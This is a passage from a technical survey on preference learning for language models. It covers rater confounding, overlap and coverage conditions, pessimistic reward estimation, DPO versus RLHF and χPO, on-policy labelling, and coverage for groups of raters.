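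This is good news about overlap in PRISM, but the study's design probably helped. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial issue, which spreads each person's conversations across topics. Demographic mixing also doesn't guarantee that experts and lay people ask the same questions. On an ordinary platform, users' jobs alone separate their prompts to some extent. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that technical help is most common among users in computer-related jobs, while managers and people in non-professional jobs mostly want help with writing.

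Confounding can even be useful while raters keep these habits. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM raters back to compare four models without knowing which was which. They had tuned one model on PRISM with a separate learned profile for each person, and another on everyone's pooled labels. Raters picked the personalised model's first response in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5% and the untuned model's in 22.0%. After longer conversations, their ratings of the two tuned models differed by only 1.5 points out of 100.

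One reason Kirk and colleagues give is that different people already tend to ask different kinds of questions, so pooled training can adapt to the people who typically ask each kind. If experts write all the medical prompts, a pooled model learns which medical answers experts like without being told who is asking. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the limited number of labels per person could also explain why personal profiles added so little. If their explanation is right, the benefit disappears once lay people start asking medical questions, because they will get answers that suit experts.

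### Potential labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse the problem with the tools statisticians use to study medical treatments. Each comparison corresponds to a treatment, and its label is the outcome. For every rater and comparison there is a potential label L(x; y, y′), which is 1 if the rater would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. This label is defined even if the rater never sees the comparison, but the dataset contains it only for comparisons the rater judged.

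Three assumptions connect the recorded labels to the missing ones:

- Consistency: the label a rater gives is that rater's potential label for the comparison shown, so L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′). Raters who receive one kind of comparison therefore have the same preferences, on average, as raters who receive another.
- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for every prompt and pair of responses.

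It follows that

Let L(x; y, y′) be the preference label a rater would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, and let L be the label observed for the prompt and responses actually shown, (X, Y, Y′). If the potential labels are independent of which prompt and responses are shown, and the observed label equals the potential label for those shown, then E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

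The first step uses unconfoundedness, and positivity ensures there are cases to average over. The second uses consistency. The left side is the share of all raters who would prefer y, and the right side is the win rate in the data.

When raters write their own prompts, unconfoundedness usually fails because some traits C affect both their prompts and their preferences. The remedy is to record these traits and estimate E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c] for each kind of rater. Unconfoundedness then has to hold only among raters with the same traits, but positivity has to hold separately for each value of C, which is the overlap condition.

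A small change to the example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose lay raters supply 10% of the medical labels, and they prefer the detailed response 30% of the time on those questions too. The pooled medical win rate is then 0.9 · 80% + 0.1 · 30% = 75%. In a population with equal numbers of experts and lay people, the true rate is 55%. A platform that knows who gave each label can estimate each group's rate and average the two to get 55%. In the original example, knowing who gave each label isn't enough, because the lay rate is missing.

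C must include every trait that affects both a rater's prompts and their preferences. However, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding background variables typically makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap less plausible. Overlap becomes less plausible here because the more a platform knows about a rater, the better it can predict what the rater will ask about.

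D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, derive a test from this tension. If every kind of rater has a probability of at least η of labelling each of two topics, no classifier can predict the topic from the rater's traits with an accuracy above 1 − η. A classifier that is right 98% of the time therefore rules out any η above 2%. Low accuracy does not establish overlap, since a better classifier might still predict the topic.

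Small differences between groups of raters add up quickly. Suppose the platform summarises each rater's chat history in a profile of independent, normally distributed numbers, and each number averages 0.2 standard deviations higher among raters who ask about medicine than among those who ask about coding. If the topics are equally common, one number predicts a rater's topic correctly 54% of the time, a hundred numbers 84%, and four hundred 98%. With four hundred, only about 7% of raters have at least a 10% chance of asking about each topic.

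### Replacing texts with features

No dataset can meet the positivity condition for whole texts, because almost all possible texts never appear in it. Estimating the effect of one attribute while holding the whole text constant raises a further problem. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's topic may affect both its tone and the reply, so the analyst should adjust for the content. But the full text already determines whether the email is polite, so the same text never appears as both polite and rude. They therefore train a network to predict the outcome if the email is polite and if it is rude, and adjust only for those two predictions. The predictions keep the information that matters for the outcome and drop wording that only reveals the tone.

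Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a similar move when they replace texts with the features that determine the reward. They call the assumption that such features exist latent sufficiency. Some of the features, written Z_X, describe only the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others, written Z_T, describe the response in the light of the prompt, such as its correctness or length. With Z′_T for the features of the second response, overlap becomes

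0 < P(Z_X = z, Z_T = t, Z′_T = t′ | C = c) < 1

for every combination of features and every kind of rater. A developer can then predict a label for a new comparison from old comparisons with the same features, even if nobody has seen the new texts before.

The model has to include the prompt's features because the prompt changes how much people value a feature of the response. This interaction does not cancel in a comparison, although a term that depends only on the prompt does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in creative writing.

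Whether overlap fails on the platform depends on the choice of features. If the topic affects what counts as a good response, lay raters have to label some medical questions, though not all of them. If the topic matters only because medical questions tend to be harder and have higher stakes, lay raters' labels on difficult, high-stakes coding questions could carry over to medicine. If nothing about the prompt matters, lay raters prefer the detailed response 30% of the time on all prompts. All three views fit the labels in the opening example, so a developer who picks one is relying on an assumption.

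### Two correlated features

Overlap can also be small but not zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm this causes using UltraFeedback, where each response has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They computed labels from a reward equal to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score. They trained the reward model only on the texts and labels, so it had to infer both features.

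They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons. The sets differed in the correlation between the two score gaps, that is, in how often the more truthful response also followed instructions better. They tested each fitted model on two test sets. One had the same correlation as the model's training data, and the other was shifted to contain only pairs in which the two features favoured different responses.

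| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only pairs on which the features conflict show how raters weigh one feature against the other. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, such pairs make up a share ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of the data. This share falls from half at zero correlation to 14% at 0.9, which reduces the number of informative comparisons from 7,500 to about 2,200. Accuracy on similar data fell by only 1.7 points, so a developer using an ordinary held-out test would hardly have noticed the problem. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

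The features are uncorrelated in the first row, so its gap of almost 5 points has another cause. When two features conflict, their contributions to the reward partly cancel, which leaves smaller differences in reward that are harder to judge. The fall of 6.7 points from the first row to the last is therefore the better measure of the effect of poor overlap. This fall is a loss of precision that more data would reduce, since every combination of features still occurs. The experiment includes no differences between raters, so it is evidence about overlap in features but not about confounding.

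### Objectives tied to prompts

A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar addresses confounding. In HH-RLHF, raters judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness, and answers to prompts written to provoke harmful output by harmlessness. The experiment uses a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels, so that both sets of prompts have labels for both criteria. The trait C is the rater's objective, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

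The team varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. At 50% the two are unrelated. At 100%, as in the original data, no label says which response to a harmful prompt is more helpful, or which response to an ordinary request is more harmless. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The team compared three reward models, all of which received the objective but not the type of prompt:

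- The base model adds the objective to the numbers that represent the prompt and response, and computes a reward from the whole list.
- The multihead model first computes 512 shared features from the texts, then turns them into a reward with a separate small network for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared features. Training adjusts the features so that they predict the labels well but make this guess hard.

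The adversarial method is a form of balancing because it pushes the shared features towards the same distribution under both objectives. Its loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss minus λ times the guessing network's loss, with λ set to 1. The guessing network is trained to reduce its own loss, while the features are trained to increase it. The objective serves as a stand-in for the type of prompt, which the model isn't given.

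| Objective matches prompt in training | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

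When the tie is complete, all three models score below 55% on mismatched comparisons, and their ranking reverses, with the most elaborate model doing worst. A few mismatched labels give the adversarial model more than half of the improvement it gets from breaking the tie altogether. At 90%, the training set contains about 3,000 of these labels, and the model's accuracy is 5.4 points higher than with none.

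Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results only weakly support their conclusion that separate heads make a reward model more robust to the link between prompts and objectives. The multihead model seems to be better in general, but its lead over the base model shrinks as confounding grows, from 2.9 points with no link to 0.4 points at 90%. The evidence for the adversarial part is stronger, because its lead over the multihead model rises from 0.8 points at 50% to 2.7 at 80% and 2.6 at 90%.

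Every mismatched label is synthetic, in both training and test, which complicates the comparison between rows. A model trained on more of these labels has more opportunity to learn to imitate whatever produced them, and this may explain some of the improvement. The comparison would be much more convincing if people had supplied the second set of labels.

The models were also given each rater's objective, which a real platform does not have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for the reasons behind their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographics and past interactions. Inferring objectives from raters' own prompts would recreate the problem, because the inferred objective would again be correlated with the prompt.

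### What balancing can remove

Adversarial balancing removes features that reveal the rater's objective, but some of these features also affect the reward. In HH-RLHF, for example, whether a prompt asks for something dangerous is a good predictor of a harmlessness objective, and it also determines whether a refusal is a good response. The prompt's features must stay in the model to capture interactions like this.

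Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, prove that a representation that loses such information can give biased estimates even with unlimited data. A representation can safely discard noise, as well as features that influence who gets which treatment but don't affect the outcome. However, overly strong balancing or too small a representation can also discard features that influence both, which is not safe. They propose computing bounds on the resulting bias and deferring a decision when the bounds don't determine its sign. The HH-RLHF experiment showed no visible harm, since the adversarial model did at least as well as the multihead model on matched comparisons, though a larger λ might have changed that.

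Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, use a two-feature example to show that perfect balance and perfect training accuracy still do not guarantee accuracy in use. To adapt their example to responses, suppose that raters always choose the more accurate response, which is always the shorter one in the training data but always the longer one in use. A representation that keeps only accuracy and one that keeps only length both predict every training label. Both are also perfectly balanced, because the gap in each feature is equally likely to favour the first or second response, both in training and in use. Yet the representation based on length gets every comparison in use wrong. The training labels and the unlabelled texts from deployment provide no way to tell which representation to trust.

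### What can be learned without overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their assumptions are sufficient for identifiability but not necessary. A developer can do without overlap by assuming more about the reward, accepting a range instead of a single number, or asking a narrower question.

Suppose experts also label some coding questions and prefer the detailed response 60% of the time there. Lay people still label no medical questions. If moving from coding to medicine changes the log odds by the same amount for both groups, the lay log odds on medical questions are

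log(0.3/0.7) + log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.13,

which corresponds to 53%. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same reasoning for medical treatments, where an effect that is constant across patients can be estimated in the groups with overlap and applied to the rest. On the platform, the only way to check that the shift is the same is to collect the missing lay labels.

Bounds require much weaker assumptions. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, separate the cases that the data cover from those they don't, and let the average outcome in the uncovered cases take any possible value. Suppose that after launch, lay people ask a share s of the medical questions. The detailed response then wins between 0.8(1 − s) and 0.8(1 − s) + s of the time. If s is 20%, the range is 64% to 84%, and if s is 50%, it is 40% to 90%. As long as lay people ask fewer than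 37.5% of the medical questions, the majority prefers the detailed response whatever lay people think of it.

Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. If the developer assumes that the lay win rate differs by at most 20 points between coding and medicine, the rate on medical questions must lie between 10% and 50%. With s at 20%, the overall range shrinks to between 66% and 74%. The developer has to choose both L and the measure of distance, and labels on coding questions alone can't confirm either choice. Repeating the calculation with several values of L at least shows how much the conclusion depends on L.

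Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, bound the error that remains in a model's estimated loss when a developer has weighted the data to match a new population but could not observe some traits of the people who wrote or labelled the texts. The bound is a product of five factors. Two can be computed from the data, and measure how poorly the observed features predict the loss and how uneven the weights are. The other three describe how much the hidden traits would improve the prediction, how much they would change the weights, and how closely these two effects are related. The developer can only guess these three, for instance by treating an observed variable as hidden and measuring its influence. The method also assumes overlap in the full set of variables, observed and hidden, so it addresses unrecorded expertise but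 not a complete absence of lay raters.

The narrower question of what the people who currently ask medical questions prefer can be answered directly from the data. The answer is 80%, and it requires no assumption about anyone else. Statisticians call the general practice trimming, which means dropping the cases without overlap and estimating the average for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues warn that trimming changes the quantity being estimated and may leave very few cases when there are many traits. In the example with four hundred numbers per profile, requiring a 10% chance of each topic would leave only 7% of the raters.

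Giving medical questions to randomly chosen lay raters would remove the need for most of these assumptions, and 400 labels would be enough to estimate their average win rate to within about 5 percentage points. But people may value different things when judging answers to a stranger's medical question than when worried about their own health. If so, the new labels would measure what lay people prefer as outside judges, and estimating what lay patients prefer would still require some assumptions.

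## Coverage needed to train a policy on learned preferences

Training a policy on a fitted reward pushes it toward the highest-scoring responses, so it tends to find responses whose scores are too high. Large overestimates are most likely for responses that are rare in the data.

### The error in a reward difference

Take the linear reward r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y). Let z* be the feature difference between a response that the policy might write and an ordinary response to the same prompt. The true reward gap is η·z* and the fitted gap is η̂·z*, so the error is e·z*, where e = η̂ − η. Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons in the data. If Σ has full rank, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

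|e·z*| = |(Σ^(1/2) e)·(Σ^(−1/2) z*)| ≤ √(eᵀ Σ e) · √(z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z*).

The first factor is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps on the training comparisons. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)), where d is the number of features and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of rewards they allow. The second factor is the length of z* measured by the inverse covariance. It doesn't depend on the labels, so a developer can compute it before collecting any. If z* has a component in a direction that never varies in the data, the length is infinite, which is the rank condition again.

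Suppose that the two responses differ only by one unit of jargon in 990 of 1,000 comparisons, and only by one table in the other 10. Then Σ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a difference of one unit of jargon has length 1.005 and a difference of one table has length 10. When the responses are about equally good, the standard error of a fitted gap is 2/√n times the length, which is about 0.06 for jargon and 0.63 for tables. Even if raters don't care about tables, the fit could easily predict that a response with a table wins 65% of the time. Splitting the comparisons evenly would bring both standard errors to 0.09. The problem would barely affect the score on an ordinary held-out test, because 99% of the test comparisons would be about jargon.

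Training a policy makes this problem worse because it favors features whose weights are overestimated. If 100 features like the table each vary in only 10 comparisons and none matters to raters, the errors in their weights average zero, but the largest will typically be about 1.6. A policy that adds the feature with the highest fitted weight will appear to gain about 1.6 points of reward but actually gain nothing.

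### Pessimism

One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each fitted reward gap before choosing a policy. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. The pessimistic estimate of Zhu and colleagues is

η̂·z* − f · √(z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z*),

where z* is now the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector, and f is the bound on the first factor above. For a simple version, subtract two standard errors. If the fitted gain is 0.5 for jargon and 1.0 for a table, the pessimistic values are 0.37 and −0.26, so the policy adds jargon and leaves out the table.

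Pessimism reduces the coverage that a developer needs. Let J(π) be the true lead of policy π over the reference and L(π) a lower estimate of it, so that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. If π̂ has the highest L, then for any other policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about π alone, so if the data cover one good policy well, π̂ is nearly as good, even if they cover other policies poorly. This guarantee does not extend to a policy that maximises the fitted reward, because its shortfall also depends on the error in its own score, and it could be any policy in the class. Zhu and colleagues showed that this greedy choice falls short by at least 0.1 on average in the four-response problem. In the same problem, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n with high probability.

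The reference vector matters because comparisons determine only differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so (1, 1) has infinite length, and a penalty based on that length would rule out the first response. With (1, 0) as the reference, the penalty uses the difference (0, 1), which has length 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

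### Coverage of pairs

Neural reward models have no fixed feature covariance. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to general reward functions. For a candidate reward r, let Δ_r(y, y′) be the true gap between two responses minus the gap that r gives them. In the notation for prompts and responses that *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses, their coverage coefficient for a policy π is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of

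E[Δ_r(y, y′)] / √(E_data[Δ_r(y, y′)²]),

or zero if that value is negative. In the numerator, y comes from π and y′ from a reference policy. In the denominator, both responses come from the comparisons in the data. The coefficient is large if a reward function can be nearly right on the recorded pairs and still badly underestimate the lead of π over the reference.

Coverage depends on which responses are compared, as well as on how often each one appears in the data. In the earlier example with four responses, raters compared A with B and C with D, but never a technical response with a plain one. Response A makes up a quarter of the data, so a policy that always writes A has a density ratio of only 4. But if the reference policy always writes C, the coefficient is infinite, because the labels don't determine the gap between A and C. When the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently,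 any two responses that occur in the data will sometimes be compared. The coefficient is then at most the square root of the largest density ratio, if the reference is the distribution that supplied the second response.

The method of Zhan and colleagues keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then searches for the policy that outperforms the reference policy by the most under the least favourable of these reward functions. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the coefficient. The coefficient is zero for the reference policy, so with high probability the trained policy does at least as well as the reference. They acknowledge that the search is computationally hard in general.

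Zhan and colleagues also prove that labels on whole responses require more coverage than rewards for each step. When rewards are observed directly, the data only need to cover one good policy step by step, a result cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). For comparisons of whole sequences, Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which every step has good coverage, but no method finds a good policy however many labels there are. The density ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time. If a policy is 10% more likely than the data to write each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the response is about 13,800. Shared features can make the coefficient far smaller, but this requires assuming that they determine the reward.

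### From global coverage to one good policy

Researchers use three main coverage conditions, listed here from strongest to weakest. Each limits the density ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), where π_ref is the starting model and also produced the responses in the data.

| Condition | Policies with a bounded density ratio | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every policy in the class | Greedy maximisation; offline direct preference optimization |
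| Coverage near the reference | Every policy within a given KL divergence of π_ref | RLHF with a bounded reward model |
| Single-policy coverage | One good policy | Pessimistic methods |

The last condition is weaker than the second only if the good policy lies within the given KL divergence. Global coverage is unachievable for unrestricted text. If the class includes, for every response y, a policy that always outputs y, then bounding the ratio by C requires π_ref(y | x) to be at least 1/C for every y. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so C would have to be at least that large.

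### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rests on a formula for the policy that maximises E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref):

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO objective,

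Σ log σ(τ log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − τ log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

If the data determined the reward of every response, maximising this objective would give the same policy as RLHF. Song and colleagues show how the results of the two methods differ when the data leave some rewards undetermined.

Song and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and three responses. Suppose the starting model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and raters like the first two equally. The best policy is then the starting model. A policy that writes the three responses 45%, 45% and 10% of the time fits the comparisons just as well, as does one that writes them 5%, 5% and 90% of the time, because both keep the first two equally likely. But both have infinite KL divergence from the starting model, which makes the regularised objective minus infinity. They prove the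 failure even under an assumption that favours DPO, that its implied rewards are nearly correct on the data. The 45–45–10 policy meets this assumption because its implied rewards are off by only 0.105τ.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. But the DPO objective does not directly depend on how much probability has moved to the third response, because no comparison includes it.

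RLHF with a separate reward model does register this. During training it samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the fitted reward r̂ and computes the KL penalty on the same samples. Song and colleagues call this "online" training, although it involves no new labels. Suppose r̂ always lies between −R and R. The trained policy must score at least as well as the starting model, whose penalty is zero, so

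E_π[r̂] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂], and therefore KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/τ.

The data then need to cover only policies within this divergence. If ε is the mean squared reward error on the data, the shortfall is at most of order C_near · √ε for RLHF and C_global · √ε for DPO, where each C is the largest density ratio under the corresponding condition.

The result is more convincing as a criticism of DPO than as a guarantee for RLHF. With R = 5 and τ = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 100, and Song and colleagues note that the density ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence. An unbounded reward model could fail on the same three responses, and even a bounded one can be wrong about the third. Sampling that response more often without labelling it does not correct the error.

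They also tested a compromise called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO objective. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

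The lower divergence is expected because HyPO penalises it directly. The higher win rates are better evidence that offline DPO was drifting towards worse responses, though they come from only three training runs per method. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those of full RLHF in earlier work on the same task.

### A penalty that tracks coverage

The KL penalty is a poor measure of how far the accuracy of a reward model carries over to a new policy. Let e be the error in the gap between a response and a reference response, and write E_ref for averages over responses from π_ref. Then

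E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The quantity E_π[π/π_ref] is the average density ratio under the new policy, which is the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref up to constants. To see how it differs from KL, suppose a policy writes some rare response 10% of the time and keeps the other responses in their original proportions.

| Response's share of the data | KL divergence | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio |
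|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 100,000 | 10,001 |

From the first row to the last, the KL divergence rises by less than 1, while the average density ratio grows more than 5,000-fold.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which penalises both the KL and χ² divergences from the reference policy. χPO replaces log ρ in the DPO objective with ρ + log ρ, where ρ = π/π_ref is the density ratio, and limits extreme values. For a reward range of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.05, a KL penalty alone allows ρ to reach e^20, or about 485 million, while the combined penalty limits it to the order of 21.

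Their example has n comparisons and four responses. A safe response with reward 0.5 makes up half the data. Two rare responses each make up 1/(2n) of it, and the developer knows that one has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. The fourth response has reward 0 and makes up the rest. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and the fit may then favour the wrong one. No method can find the best response in that case, but a good method should stay with the safe one. For n = 1,000 and a penalty strength of 0.05, the KL penalty gives a policy that produces the rare response with reward 0 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the combined penalty. Strengthening the KL penalty helps, but the policy then produces the fourth response more often. Even at the best strength, the KL policy's reward is about 0.03 below that of the safe response, compared with 0.003 for the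 combined penalty at 0.05.

In general, the number of comparisons χPO needs grows in proportion to the average density ratio of the good policy it is measured against, so single-policy coverage is enough. The number also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in other analyses of the Bradley–Terry model. To get the best rate, the developer has to set the penalty strength based on the good policy's coverage, which is unknown.

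Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the same inequality to prompts and responses together. The error in a policy's average reward is at most the root-mean-square reward error in the training data, multiplied by the square root of the average density ratio. They split this multiplier into a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy. On the coding and medical platform, where medical questions go from 2% of comparisons to 40% of use, the prompt factor is

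√(0.4 · 20 + 0.6 · 0.61) ≈ 2.9.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the training error is 0.05. If the policy shifts on every prompt as in the first row of the table, the policy factor is 1.35 and the bound is 0.20. With the shift in the second row, the factor is 10 and the bound is 1.45, which exceeds the full range of rewards. The bound is therefore most useful for identifying whether prompts or responses are the bigger problem. Its training error is also defined on an absolute reward scale, and Tang and colleagues note that developers typically can't observe it from comparisons. Measuring rewards relative to a reference response, as in the inequality above, avoids part of this problem because the unknown constant for each prompt cancels.

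### Collecting new labels from the current policy

A developer who can pay for more labels can also change the coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of on-policy DPO in which, each round, the developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled and trains the next policy on them. A better policy produces good responses more often, so the next batch contains more information about them. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until sampling noise limits it.

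They compare this with any method that only has pairs from the starting model. Let C measure how well the starting model covers the features of the target policy, with higher values for worse coverage. Let R bound the distance between the weights of the two policies and let ε be the acceptable error in the weights. Apart from constants and further logarithmic factors, the numbers of labels are

- at least C/ε² for offline methods;
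- the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO.

In the worst case, C is about e^R. For R = 7 and ε = 0.1, that gives about 110,000 labels offline and 5,000 on-policy. Poor coverage still sets a minimum number of labels, because on-policy DPO needs a first batch of order C. New responses also don't help with prompts missing from the data. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels, one reward function and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features.

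Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to vary in every feature direction. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on C. Choosing the set requires a calculation over every possible prompt and response, which isn't feasible for free text without some shortcut.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from another reward model. They measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

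| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes over the data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The results agree with the theory, but on-policy training received new labels in every round while offline training reused the same ones, so some of the 4-point advantage may come from having more labels. Giving the offline method three times as many pairs from the starting model would separate this effect from the one the theory predicts. With human raters, the extra labels would also make on-policy training more expensive.

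### Coverage for each group of raters

When raters have different reward functions, the data must cover the relevant comparisons for every group whose reward the developer uses. With separate linear rewards, the error bound for group g uses Σ_g, the average of z zᵀ over the comparisons that group labelled, and n_g, the number of labels it gave.

Suppose the platform has 10,000 comparisons, half of which vary only jargon and half only tables. Coverage is excellent by the pooled covariance, with a standard error of 0.03 for each weight. But lay raters supplied 500 of the labels, and only 10 of those were about tables. The standard error of the lay raters' weight for tables is 0.63, the same as in the first example. The 4,990 expert labels about tables don't reduce it unless the developer assumes that the two groups' rewards have something in common.

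How much this matters depends on whose reward the policy is meant to maximise. If lay people are 5% of users, the standard error of the population-average weight for tables is 0.04, which is probably acceptable, but it rises to 0.32 if they are half of users. The standard error is the full 0.63 for a separate lay policy, and also for a policy that maximises the reward of the worst-off group when that group is the lay people.

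The inequality behind the bound of Tang and colleagues also implies that a low average error can hide a much larger error for one group of raters. If the reward model takes the rater's group as an input, a change in the mix of groups counts as a change in prompts. Serving only a group that supplied 5% of the labels gives a density ratio of 20, so the error for that group can be up to √20, or about 4.5, times the pooled error. A pooled root-mean-square error of 0.1 is therefore compatible with an error of 0.45 for that group.

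Even if every group labels the same mix of comparisons, coverage can differ between groups because they want different policies. The platform's users with screen readers, for example, need responses without tables. If almost all the data consist of responses with tables, the density ratio is close to 1 for a policy that suits everyone else and very high for one that suits these users. More labels from them on the same responses would make the estimate of their reward more precise for responses like those already in the data. Training a policy for them also requires labels on responses written for them, and on-policy sampling will produce such responses only if the policy it samples from serves this group.

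Pessimism protects a poorly covered group from responses it would dislike, but it also withholds responses the group wants until there is enough evidence. If lay raters really favour a table by 1 point, a typical estimate needs about 20 relevant labels to stay above zero after subtracting two standard errors. With 10, the cautious policy for lay people will usually leave the table out, while the policy for better-covered experts with the same preference includes it. The penalty pulls the policies for small groups towards the reference policy, so the developer should check whether the reference suits those groups.

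Park and colleagues' earlier bound, on pessimistic policies built from a shared representation, holds for several raters with different rewards. It assumes that all raters' comparisons come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to lay raters who rarely see tables. If the developer already knows the shared representation, a group's comparisons would need to vary only in the few directions along which raters differ.

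The bounds in this section assume a single reward function. They apply to a known group of raters if the developer fits the group's reward to that group's labels and those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They don't account for mistakes in sorting raters into groups. They also generally don't apply to pooled labels, because disagreement among raters makes the pooled labels depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

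When no single reward function explains the preferences, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. They prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough. Intuitively, the data must also show how that policy fares against its rivals, including rare ones. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under a condition stronger than single-policy coverage but weaker than global coverage. A developer who pools disagreeing raters and trains for win rates therefore needs broader coverage than the single-reward theorems suggest.

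## Correcting for a changed prompt distribution and computing confidence intervals

After launch, users may send a different mix of prompts from the one in the training data. A developer who knows the new mix can give more weight to comparisons that were too rare in the training data. The weighted data then resemble the new mix, but the estimates depend on fewer labels, and a confidence interval has to reflect that.

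### Weighting by the density ratio

The correction relies on the covariate-shift assumption. For a given prompt, pair of responses and type of rater, the probability that the rater prefers the first response must be the same in the data and in deployment. Only the frequencies of these combinations may differ.

Let p(d) and q(d) be the frequencies of comparison d in the data and in use, and let ℓ(d) be the average loss of a reward function on it, meaning the negative log-likelihood of the label. The average loss in use is

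Σ q(d) ℓ(d) = Σ p(d) · [q(d) / p(d)] · ℓ(d).

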